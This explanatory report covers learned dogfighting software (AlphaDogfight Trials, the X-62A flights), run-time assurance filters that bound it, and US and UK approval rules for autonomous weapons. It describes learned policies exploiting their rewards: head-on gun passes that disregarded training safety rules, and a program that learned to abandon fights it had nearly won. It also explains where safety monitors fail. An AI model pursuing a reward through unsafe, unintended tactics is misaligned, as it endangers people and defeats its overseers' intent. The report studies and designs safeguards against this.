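The X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California, has flown under software that learned its own tactics by trial and error, whereas engineers wrote the rules that Patriot's software applied. The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted some of the unexpected behaviour that this learning produced. They let the software choose manoeuvres that nobody had written down, and used separate safeguards to limit what those manoeuvres could do.

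### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA began with a simulator tournament of one-on-one dogfights, the AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams entered programs in the final in August 2020. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) is an account from the Johns Hopkins University laboratory that ran the event. The winning program came from Heron Systems, which was not one of the usual defence contractors. It then fought a human F-16 pilot, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course, and won all five fights.

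*A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) explains that human pilots in a dogfight normally manoeuvre to get behind the enemy. Heron's program flew at Banger head-on and hit him with very accurate gunfire as they met. Only in the last fight did Banger survive the first passes, by manoeuvring aggressively, and he still lost. Training rules discourage head-on gun attacks because the two jets may collide. According to The Washington Times (2024), nobody had yet trained the program to follow the rules that keep pilots safe.

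The program also had advantages that no real aircraft would have. The simulator supplied its opponent's exact position, speed and attitude, which DeMay and colleagues call unrealistic. The program could also make head-on attacks without danger, while the life of a pilot doing the same in a real jet would depend on his aim.

### How rewards produce tactics

The best programs used reinforcement learning. The program tries an action, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself so that actions leading to higher totals become more likely. It ends up with a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over a fight of T steps:

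maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

Nobody tells the program how to earn the reward. In the trials, an aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was (3,000 − d)/2,500. Closer shots therefore did more damage, but at a given distance a shot from the front did as much as one from behind.

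Lockheed Martin's program, which came second and also beat the pilot 5–0, shows how much a policy's behaviour depends on its reward. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the training of three policies and a fourth that switched between them. One policy, whose reward depended partly on the angle from the opponent's tail, learned to get behind its opponent. The other two, whose rewards ignored this angle, learned to attack from every side, including head-on. The rewards may not explain the whole difference, because these two policies also began their training fights with one aircraft already in a position to fire.

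A hypothetical example shows why such a small change matters. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. Over 100 fights, chasing the enemy's tail produces 60 wins and 40 losses, for a total of 20. Attacking head-on produces 70 wins, 25 losses and 5 collisions. If the designers forgot to score collisions, the head-on attack totals 45 and the program will learn it. With a penalty of 10 points per collision, the total falls to −5 and the program will learn to chase. The two tactics tie at a penalty of 5 points. Someone has to choose the penalty, and omitting it has the same effect as setting it to zero.

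Training favours whatever raises the score, so the same search produces both useful and harmful tactics. The head-on attack might be an excellent tactic for an expendable uncrewed aircraft but a terrible one in an exercise against a colleague.

Designers can add rewards for intermediate steps that experts consider good (reward shaping). DeMay and colleagues warn that this often encourages unintended behaviour and limits the program's ability to find the best policy, since the designers have already specified part of the answer. Pope and colleagues encountered such unintended behaviour. To give their program more practice at shooting, they made the simulated aircraft ten times harder to destroy during training, and they gave the program no information about how much damage its opponent had taken. In the final against Heron, it tended to break off inside 800 feet to prepare for the next pass,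 even though its opponent was often nearly destroyed. They concluded that they had inadvertently trained it to give up fights it had nearly won.

Penalties in the reward make bad behaviour rarer but do not rule it out. Any aircraft that dropped below 1,000 feet lost the fight, and Pope and colleagues penalised their policies for flying too low. The thirteen versions they evaluated still lost 30 of 3,900 fights by dropping below that height. The version they submitted never did so in its 300 fights, but a later version with more training did so three times.

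They also found a fault in a program that had seemed perfectly repeatable. On a different type of graphics processor, identical inputs produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million. Because the program made 50 decisions a second, these differences accumulated until some wins became losses. Cutting off the extra decimal places made the program behave the same way across processors. Changing the processor can evidently reduce technical predictability even when the software is unchanged.

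### From the simulator to a real F-16

DARPA ran the trials to prepare for a larger programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE). ACE software first controlled the X-62A in December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The Air Force Research Laboratory reports 12 flights that month, shared between ACE and its own programme for longer-range combat. Trimble's *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A* reports that four companies supplied software for the ACE flights. At this stage the opponents were simulated.

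According to an official Air Force account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the ACE team had completed 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software by September 2023. That month the X-62A fought crewed F-16s without live weapons. The testers began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

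The X-62A had several layers of protection. Its flight controls include what a Lockheed engineer called a "sandbox", where learned software sends commands as if to a simulator. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes automatic "safety trips" that the team put around the sandbox to prevent dangerous actions. According to the Pentagon, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), the team also trained and tested the software to respect requirements that included the aircraft's flight limits, collision avoidance, combat training rules and clear avenues of fire. Two safety pilots sat in the cockpit, and either could disconnect the software. Kohler reports that they never needed to do so during the dogfights.

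If the two jets were closing at 1,200 miles per hour, they would have covered 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds. The safety pilots would have had only that long to notice, decide and act if one aircraft had turned suddenly towards the other at the nearest point. The automatic trips and the gradual build-up of the tests therefore probably mattered more in the closest passes than the pilots did.

A speaker in DARPA's video, quoted by The War Zone, said there were "no violations of the training rules" in the test campaign. This is encouraging, but it is the programme's own assessment, and the Air Force's announcement gives no count of how often the trips intervened. Officials also withheld the record of wins and losses, citing national security. Twenty-one flights with constantly changing software are far too few to establish a low accident rate.

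Colonel James Valpiani, commandant of the Air Force's test pilot school, said that some of the software's behaviour had differed from what testers expected, though he gave no examples. In Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024), he explained that trust in ACE meant achieving the objectives of a dogfight while complying with established flying norms. Under that definition, the software may fly in ways no human would, as long as it follows those norms.

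Part of the surprise came from moving from simulation to real flight. The programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, told DefenseScoop that the first flights had produced no major problems but had differed in some respects from the simulations. The earlier simulations had also left out the rules needed to avoid overstressing the airframe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Training without those rules did not discourage violent turns, so the team added the limits before live flight.

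The safety trips also let the team learn faster. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that its engineers could fly a program, update it from the flight data and fly it again within hours, without new airworthiness problems. As long as the limits stay the same and do not depend on how the learned software works, engineers do not have to prove each new version safe before they fly it. They still have to find out whether it performs well and which retesting rules apply.

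### The monitor, the backup and the switch

Safety trips are a form of run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) cites an aviation industry standard for it, published the same year. A run-time assurance system has three parts besides the complex controller it supervises. A monitor measures the aircraft's state and calculates how close it is to a limit. A backup controller, simple enough for engineers to analyse thoroughly, can fly one safe manoeuvre. A switching rule determines when the backup takes over and when it gives control back.

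The F-16 already has a version of this for human pilots. Its ground-collision system compares the aircraft's path with the terrain, and if it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The remedy is the same whether the pilot is unconscious or disoriented, so the system does not have to detect the cause of the dive.

The difficult part is the timing of the switch. If the monitor waits until the aircraft reaches the limit, the backup may no longer have room to recover. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, solve this by simulating the backup manoeuvre continuously from the aircraft's current state. Let x be that state, and let h(x) be the margin to the limit, positive on the safe side. Let φ(t, x) be where the aircraft would be after t seconds if the backup took over now. The recoverable margin is then:

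h_I(x) = min{ h_b(φ(T, x)), the smallest value of h(φ(t, x)) for t from 0 to T }

The first term shows whether, after T seconds, the aircraft has reached a condition that the backup can maintain indefinitely, such as having completed a turn away from a boundary. The second is the closest the aircraft would come to the limit during the manoeuvre. If h_I is positive, the backup can still keep the aircraft within the limit. A simple switch lets the learned software fly while h_I is comfortably above zero, and hands control to the backup before h_I reaches zero.

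The monitor only has to check whether the backup can still recover the aircraft from wherever the learned software has taken it, so nobody has to predict what that software will do.

### Changing the command as little as possible

A simple switch is wasteful, because it throws away the whole of the learned command even if only one part of it is dangerous. If a jet is turning sharply and diving too fast, the backup may stop the turn as well as the dive. A control barrier function lets the filter correct only the dangerous part. The function is the safety margin h, and the filter requires its rate of change, ḣ, to satisfy:

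ḣ ≥ −αh

The constant α, in units of one per second, sets how quickly the aircraft may use up its remaining margin. (The general theory, set out in *Safety on the Fly* (2024), allows a more flexible function in place of αh.) Among all the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the learned software asked for. If u_L is the learned command and u the command that the filter sends on:

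choose u to minimise ‖u − u_L‖², subject to ḣ ≥ −αh

If the learned command already satisfies the condition, it goes through untouched.

For an altitude floor, h is the height above the floor and ḣ is the vertical speed. With α at 0.1 per second, the aircraft may descend at up to 30 metres a second when it is 300 metres above the floor, and at up to 10 metres a second at 100 metres. If the learned software commands a left turn and a descent of 50 metres a second at 300 metres, the filter reduces the descent to 30 metres a second and does not change the turn. At the same height, it would not change a commanded descent of 20 metres a second.

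If an aircraft keeps descending as fast as the condition allows, its descent steadily slows and it never reaches the floor. Its height above the floor follows h(t) = 300e^(−0.1t), so it takes 11 seconds to fall from 300 metres to 100 and another 23 to fall to 10.

A lower α gives more protection but rules out more manoeuvres. Suppose the software has learned to hide the aircraft from radar by diving towards a valley at 25 metres a second. The table shows how low the aircraft can continue that dive under different limits.

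| α (per second) | Fastest descent at 300 m | Fastest descent at 100 m | Lowest height for a 25 m/s dive | Upward acceleration needed at 300 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15 m/s | 5 m/s | 500 m | 0.08 g |
| 0.1 | 30 m/s | 10 m/s | 250 m | 0.3 g |
| 0.2 | 60 m/s | 20 m/s | 125 m | 1.2 g |
| 0.5 | 150 m/s | 50 m/s | 50 m | 7.6 g |

Halving α from 0.1 to 0.05 doubles the height at which the aircraft must start to level out, from 250 metres to 500. If the valley is only 300 metres above the floor, the aircraft can no longer use the tactic. Raising the floor also restricts descent. With α at 0.1, an aircraft 300 metres above the old floor may descend at only 20 metres a second if the floor is raised by 100 metres. Neither restriction would show up in a count of accidents.

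The last column shows why α cannot be set arbitrarily high. An aircraft descending at the limit must slow its descent at a rate of α²h, expressed here in g, the acceleration due to gravity. At 0.5 per second and 300 metres, this is 7.6 g on top of the 1 g of normal flight, close to the most an F-16 can take. The simple condition also assumes the filter can set vertical speed instantly, but a real jet has to pitch up first. *Safety on the Fly* lists limits on what the controls can do as an open difficulty for these methods, along with outside disturbances and deriving a suitable function while the system is running.

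### The filter in flight

Singletary and colleagues tested a filter based on barrier functions on the X-62A in September 2024. Over five flights they completed fourteen test points, with a human pilot in the role of the unpredictable controller. He deliberately tried to break the limits. Their filter did not use the minimal-change rule, because calculating it for a full aircraft model takes too much computing. It blended the pilot's command with the backup's:

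command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−β·max(0, h_I))

λ is close to zero far from the limit, where the pilot flies freely, and rises to 1 at the limit, where the backup has full control. The constant β determines how early this change begins.

In one test, the filter enforced a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to fly past both limits, and the filter stopped him each time. In another test, he spent about 25 seconds trying to roll towards a boundary on the map, and the filter kept the jet flying alongside it. When he turned away, the filter returned control to him.

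In the tests, the filter also intervened earlier than it needed to near the floor, and when the pilot kept pushing, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control passed back and forth. A stronger filter would have reduced the bobbing but left the pilot less control. The team enforced a 4 g acceleration limit by capping the command, but the aircraft exceeded it by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in more complicated ways than the model assumed. A mathematical guarantee about a model holds for the aircraft only with enough added margin to cover the differences between them.

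A determined human is a good test of whether a boundary holds, but a learned program might find states that a human would never think of. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) puts a filter over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in a simulated X-62A on course to hit another aircraft. It argues that filtering performs better than handing control directly to a cautious backup.

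Testers have also used older methods to reduce surprises. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for flight tests of such a network, assumed clear weather, a fixed altitude band and planned scenarios that were each simulated beforehand. None of these conditions can be relied on in combat against an enemy.

### Removing the safety pilot

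The Air Force intended ACE to help it build uncrewed fighters, known as collaborative combat aircraft, that would fly alongside crewed ones. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, rode in the X-62A while software controlled it on 2 May 2024, as Johns Hopkins APL reports, and DARPA confirms that combat manoeuvres continued that year. The first two uncrewed prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. In February 2026 the Air Force announced that it was equipping them with mission software from RTX and Shield AI, the company that had bought Heron Systems. Early flights of a new aircraft mostly test the airframe and basic controls, so they are weak evidence about learned combat tactics.

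With no one aboard, nobody can use the independent switch in the cockpit. A controller on the ground could have one, but it would depend on a radio link that an enemy may jam. Kendall thought human intervention would be too slow in any case. He said in December 2023 that people could watch what the software was doing, but "if you try to intervene, you're going to lose". If he is right, the automatic limits must provide nearly all the control during a fight, and people must exercise theirs before and after it.

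The X-62A tests also covered only some of the conditions these aircraft would face. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the X-62A lacked real-world sensors and had not dealt with contested environments, uncooperative adversaries or missions other than air combat. In its follow-on programme, AIR, DARPA plans to study several aircraft working together with incomplete and uncertain information.

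### Harms the aircraft cannot measure

Every limit in these tests applied to a quantity that the aircraft could measure fairly well, such as its height, acceleration or distance from a line on a map. Run-time assurance depends on such measurements. If the altimeter reads 50 metres too high, the filter will enforce a floor 50 metres lower than the one the engineers chose. The Tornado's crew had no warning that their transponder had failed, and a filter can fail in the same way if it relies on a sensor that nobody knows is faulty.

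No instrument measures whether a person is a civilian. An engineer could define h as a target-recognition program's confidence minus some threshold, say 95%, and forbid the weapon to fire when h is negative. The filter would enforce this rule correctly. But the program that mistook an armoured tractor for a tank may have been 99% confident, and the filter would then have allowed the shot, because it checks only the program's confidence and not whether the person targeted is a civilian, as the law requires.

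The word "ethical" can hide this difference. The Pentagon's update listed training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire as ethical requirements. These requirements matter, since a clear avenue of fire keeps bystanders out of the path of the bullets, but they are mostly about geometry. The X-62A had no real targets to identify, because its opponent was always an F-16 agreed on in advance.

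Geometric limits can still prevent some civilian deaths indirectly. A filter can keep a drone two kilometres from a hospital if planners know where the hospital is, or stop it from firing outside an area they have checked. This works only while the map is accurate. If a family drives into the area after the check, the filter cannot represent them, and people must still judge whom the weapon may attack.

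### Reviewing a new tactic after the flight

A filter stops the aircraft from crossing known limits, but a new tactic inside those limits may still be a bad one. People can judge the tactic after the flight, when they have more than a second to think. The AlphaDogfight organisers built a viewer that replayed each fight with the flight paths, weapon zones and control inputs. They modelled it on the tools American fighter pilots use to debrief after training. At Lockheed, experts including a former pilot watched playbacks of the learned policies, and the engineers adjusted the rewards until they were satisfied.

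Pope and colleagues mention that the experts watched only a few playbacks. This is a weakness in the method, because reviewers cannot judge a tactic that does not occur in the fights they see. Comparing every flight with the simulator's prediction, and sending reviewers the flights that differ most, would probably catch more. Recording every intervention by the filter would also help, since repeated interventions at the same limit suggest either that the software has learned something dangerous or that the limit is in the wrong place.

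Reviewers who dislike a tactic can respond in three ways. They can ask engineers to change the reward and retrain the software, which makes the tactic less likely but may also alter other behaviour. If the danger is measurable, they can add a limit to the filter, and that limit will hold regardless of what the software learns later. Or they can leave the software unchanged and order commanders not to use it in certain conditions.

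They may also allow the tactic with conditions. For Heron's head-on attack, an air force could require a minimum distance from any crewed aircraft in training. In war, it could let an uncrewed aircraft pass closer if nobody is in the line of fire behind the target. The filter can enforce the minimum distance, but it is much harder to establish whether anybody is behind the target, so the officer who authorises the mission would be responsible for that condition.

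Once an officer has watched the recording and approved the head-on attack, a resulting collision is a foreseeable error, as in the case of the second armoured tractor. An investigator then knows to question the officer who approved the attack.

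## American and British rules for approving autonomous weapons

Before an officer can launch an autonomous weapon, other people have to approve its design, test it and buy it. The United States and Britain have written rules about who makes these decisions. The American rules require approval from some of the most senior officials in the Pentagon for certain types of weapon. The British rules cover all military AI, and projects with more ethical risk go to a higher authority.

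A hypothetical loitering munition shows how the American and British rules work. It is a drone with a small warhead and a battery that lasts 40 minutes. Its crew marks an area on a map, and the drone attacks the first armoured vehicle that its neural network recognises there.

### What the American directive requires

The US Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, and the current version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and made a vague review process clear, but imposed no major new limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that American policy prohibits neither the development nor the use of autonomous weapons, although some news reports have described it as a ban.

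The basic requirement is that a weapon's design must leave its users "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and in 2018 the US government described it as a flexible term with no fixed level for every situation. According to a separate Congressional Research Service briefing (2026), nobody has to approve each attack, but a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate on its own. The munition's crew would therefore exercise most of its judgement before launch, when it chooses the area and the time.

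The directive aims to minimise failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. Its definition of failure includes malfunctions, coding errors, enemy decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. A strike on a farmer's armoured tractor would count as a failure even if every component worked.

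Under the directive, minimising failure means reducing the risk to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than as far as possible. The directive also states that the goal is not a weapon that never engages anything. This leaves room for useful weapons that sometimes make mistakes. But the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level. It leaves minimum thresholds to research overseen by the under secretary for research and engineering, so two sets of reviewers could reasonably accept quite different error rates.

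### Which weapons need senior approval

Autonomous weapons need senior approval unless they are exempt. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt. So are supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against fast or massed attacks, as long as their targets are equipment and not people. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles, and another covers non-lethal devices, such as jammers, used against equipment. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons.

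Telling the munition to attack armour is not enough to make its use semi-autonomous, because the crew must choose a more specific target. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a target that an operator has selected, but a model of tank does not. Sending the munition after a column the crew has already found is therefore semi-autonomous use, while sending it to look for any tank in the area is autonomous use and needs senior approval.

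The same drone can operate semi-autonomously or autonomously, so a service that wanted to avoid senior review could call it semi-autonomous and leave the search function in its software. The directive makes this harder. A weapon loses the exemption if it has any mode intended for autonomous operation, and commanders need approval to use or modify an exempt weapon to operate autonomously. The acquisition rules must also require a written record of each decision that a weapon is exempt. The definitions remain in dispute, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating them.

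The exemption for defensive weapons is harder to justify on safety grounds. A Patriot battery in automatic mode appears to qualify, because soldiers supervise it and it protects people against missiles that arrive quickly. A new weapon of this kind would still need testing, training and a legal review, but the most senior officials would not have to examine it. Yet soldiers were also supervising the Patriots involved in the 2003 accidents. The danger then depended more on the many friendly aircraft in the area than on the weapon's purpose, which is the basis for the exemption.

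### Who signs, and what they check

The munition needs two senior approvals. The first comes before "formal development", which for most weapons begins after the preliminary design review. The second comes before fielding, which means making the weapon available for operational use. The definition also covers prototypes, so a service cannot avoid review by calling a combat deployment an experiment.

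| Stage | Who decides or is responsible | What they must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design allows human judgement, limits time and area, and accounts for risks to non-targets. Test plans and a preliminary legal review exist. |
| Testing | The service that owns the weapon. The director of operational test and evaluation approves operational test plans for major programmes and others under that office's oversight. | The weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. |
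| Before fielding | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Tests have shown that it works and that engineers can correct it quickly. Training, monitoring and a full legal review are in place. |
| Use | Combatant commander | Use matches the weapon's design, testing, training and approval. |
| After a software change | The owning service, with the director of operational test and evaluation | The change has not weakened critical safety features. |

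All three officials at each review must approve the weapon. The directive created a working group of officials and lawyers to help them. A military service can ask this group whether a weapon needs review, and the group can give advice on a weapon before it causes trouble.

At the review before development, the officials check that the munition will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot do so, it must stop or get more input from an operator. A jammed radio link would block that input, so the munition would have to stop.

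Limiting the search area can make an autonomous weapon much safer. Suppose there is one plated tractor for every 50 square kilometres of farmland. A search area of 10 by 10 kilometres will contain two tractors on average, while an area of 2 by 2 kilometres will contain 0.08. But without good information about where the tanks are, the smaller area will also contain fewer tanks, so the commander will have to choose between endangering more tractors and finding fewer tanks.

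The officials must also consider whether the weapon's design and the plan for its use account for risks to people and things that are not targets. This is the best time to ask which civilian vehicles in the region carry steel plate, because engineers can still collect more training images at little cost.

The directive requires testing to include an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data, and before fielding the senior officials check that this is fast enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered in use. Quick reprogramming could also help preserve useful unintended behaviour. If a drone finds a safer approach along a riverbed, for example, engineers can deliberately add the tactic to the next version. But the directive has no procedure for keeping such behaviour equivalent to the one for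 correcting it.

The services must certify that operators have had enough training to exercise judgement, and give them controls that clearly show what the weapon is doing. These rules partly address Hawley's complaint that the Army treated human control as achieved once an operator was present, but they don't specify how much training is enough.

When there is an urgent military need, any of the senior reviewers can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. Even with a waiver, the Pentagon must test the weapon and obey the law of war. The Pentagon must now also notify Congress of any waiver and report to Congress each year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

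The Pentagon has published so little about the senior review that it is difficult to judge how well it works. According to a 2019 congressional report cited by Human Rights Watch (2023), no weapon was known to have gone through the review in its first seven years. In January 2023 an official declined to tell campaigners whether any had. The lack of known cases could mean that the review has discouraged the services from proposing dangerous weapons, or that they have found ways to stay within the exemptions.

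### American policy since 2025

The 2023 directive still appears to be in force, although President Trump has ordered the Pentagon to revise it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline for the revision and required a review every year afterwards. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* dates the memorandum to 5 June, which puts the deadline at 3 September 2026. No revised text seems to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without releasing it.

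The memorandum does not make clear what the revision will contain. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for reliable and controllable AI, and it orders standard testing methods. According to Mondaq's article, the update could radically change American policy.

Suppliers are unlikely to impose limits. According to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), the AI company Anthropic wanted a contractual assurance that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be free to use the technology in any way it considered lawful, and the dispute went to court. The memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy.

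The US military's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, has moved towards more autonomy, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. The doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, and states that future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. However, the directive would permit a weapon that did so if the required officials approved it.

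In September 2026 Hegseth also signed a memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Approvers must also treat delay as a risk, which is reasonable because a base may lose people to drones while it waits for a weapon to be approved. But many counter-drone weapons probably fall under the exemption for supervised defence. For them, the safety and legal reviews that the memo shortens are among the main checks before use.

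In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the director of operational test and evaluation to cut its staff from 94 to 46, arguing that it did redundant work. The services test their own weapons, but this office checks their plans and decides how much retesting a changed weapon needs. A small office can still do this for a few large programmes, but the work will be harder if the Pentagon buys many kinds of cheap drone and changes their software every few weeks.

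KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February. The auditors surveyed officials from ten AI projects, some of them weapons. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, although the directive relies on monitoring to show when a weapon needs more testing. The ten projects were a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage.

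Hegseth's reorganisation may also change who submits new weapons for review. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reports that Hegseth created a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a planned Autonomous Warfare Command with powers like those of a military service, due to begin operating by October 2027. The directive makes the existing services, the special operations command and the defence agencies responsible for design and testing, while other combatant commands have responsibilities for use. If the new command starts to develop its own weapons, the revised directive will need to make it responsible for testing them and sending them for review.

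### The British approach

The British rules are in Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, the first part of which is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Unlike the American directive, it covers all AI in defence, so the same rules apply to a program that schedules repairs and to one that picks targets. According to AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*, the ministry must follow five principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This wording is about as flexible as the American wording.

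The UK Defence Journal reports that each major organisation within the UK Ministry of Defence has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees compliance with the principles. These officers described their work in the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). Having a named officer means that project teams know whom to consult and investigators know whom to question. The American reviewers examine only the weapons submitted to them, whereas a British officer has a continuing duty to oversee all the AI in an organisation. That could make problems easier to notice early, but it also divides one person's attention among many projects.

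Project teams assess the ethical risks of their systems, which generally means working out whom a system might harm, how likely and serious the harm would be, and what would reduce it. Lower risks can stay with the organisation running the project, while higher ones go to a higher authority. The ministry has not released the second part of JSP 936, which contains the assessment toolkit, so outsiders cannot see how a team should weigh a small chance of killing a farmer against a large military benefit.

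The munition ought to score high, because it can kill people without a further human decision. The team could reach that conclusion just by recognising that the software might mistake some civilian vehicle for a military one, without thinking of armoured tractors in particular. But somebody would need more specific knowledge to propose the remedy, which is to show the software pictures of armoured tractors.

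Ranking projects by risk can catch dangers that the American exemptions miss. Assessors who knew about the crowded airspace over Iraq could have rated a defensive missile battery high-risk, even though it was meant to protect soldiers. But a team that wants its project to proceed has some reason to rate the risk low. Under the American system, the munition must go to senior officials however safe its developers believe it is. A ministry could combine the two systems by referring every lethal autonomous weapon, and any defensive weapon rated high-risk, to senior officials.

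Putting the British rules into practice has proved difficult. PulseAugur, a research aggregator, lists a June 2026 report by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow on the practical challenges of using JSP 936 to assure military AI. The Defence AI Centre has published a handbook for practitioners. Its main message, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, is that they need to manage AI risks continuously because the risks change over a system's life.

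### The legal review of new weapons

Both countries also have lawyers review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Britain is bound by the Protocol. The United States signed but never ratified it, and conducts similar reviews under its own rules. Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before development and a completed one before fielding.

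Lawyers first check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright. They then consider whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that its users cannot direct it at a particular military target. For an ordinary shell, they can answer these questions mostly from what the warhead does and how far it lands from the aiming point. The crew chooses the target, and separate legal rules apply to that choice when the crew makes it.

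Software in the munition makes part of that decision, so the lawyers need to know how often it mistakes civilian vehicles for armour, in what conditions, and how well the tests represent the places where commanders will use the munition. A test in an empty desert would reveal little about how the software performs in a farming district. Lawyers need engineers' help to judge this, and ten days is short for such a discussion if the evidence is thousands of test images. A jammer with a few fixed settings would be much quicker to review.

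Lawyers reviewing an autonomous munition might find it lawful against a tank column in open desert but unlawful in a village where they have no reason to trust its classifications. They can approve it with conditions, such as a maximum search area or a requirement to check for civilians first. The commander must then follow those conditions, so the review will do little to protect anyone if he never receives them.

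Article 36 has large gaps as an institutional control. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the results, and no international body checks them. The article also does not specify when a modified weapon counts as a new one. The American directive is clearer here because it requires a legal review of modifications as well as purchases.

### Weapons that keep learning

All these procedures base approval on evidence about a particular version of the weapon. If its software continues to learn after approval, a version that nobody has tested may kill someone.

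A munition that destroys itself has little chance to learn from its own attacks. It is more likely to send back video until it strikes, so that a computer at base can retrain the software overnight and load it onto the next day's drones. Every drone then carries the same new version. If each drone learned separately while searching, a fleet of 500 could contain 500 versions, and a test of one would be weak evidence about the others.

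The American directive requires testing after any change to a fielded system. Testers must look for new "operating states" and test each one. For the munition, these states might be travelling, searching, tracking, attacking and aborting. A table called a state transition matrix shows which states can lead to which others. If an update lets the munition go from searching to attacking without tracking the vehicle first, the matrix changes, and the whole system may need new operational tests.

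Retraining a neural network can change a weapon's behaviour without changing this table. The drone still searches, tracks and attacks in the same order, but it now tracks a tractor it used to ignore. The general duty to test changes would still apply, but the specific triggers for the most thorough tests are better suited to software that engineers write as explicit rules than to software that learns from examples.

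A new senior review is necessary only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those that officials approved. One night of learning will rarely make a substantial difference, but ninety nights may, and this gradual change should count because the comparison is with the approved version. Someone therefore has to keep that version, run it and the current one on the same scenes, and measure how far their decisions differ. Much the same problem arises under JSP 936, since a team cannot carry out a serious ethical risk assessment every night.

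Freezing the software after approval would solve this, but it would stop the weapon from adapting. Suppose an enemy changes its decoys every 45 days, and engineers need 30 days to retrain the software and test it fully. The munition will be up to date for only 15 days in every 45. If a shorter test reduces the delay to 10 days, it will be up to date for 35. Suppose also that each new version has a 2% chance of containing a dangerous new error, that full tests catch 90% of these errors, and that short tests catch half. The invented figures give the following results over 90 days:

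| Policy | New versions | Chance of releasing at least one dangerous version | Time up to date with the decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software frozen | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Full tests, 30-day delay | 2 | 0.4% | 33% |
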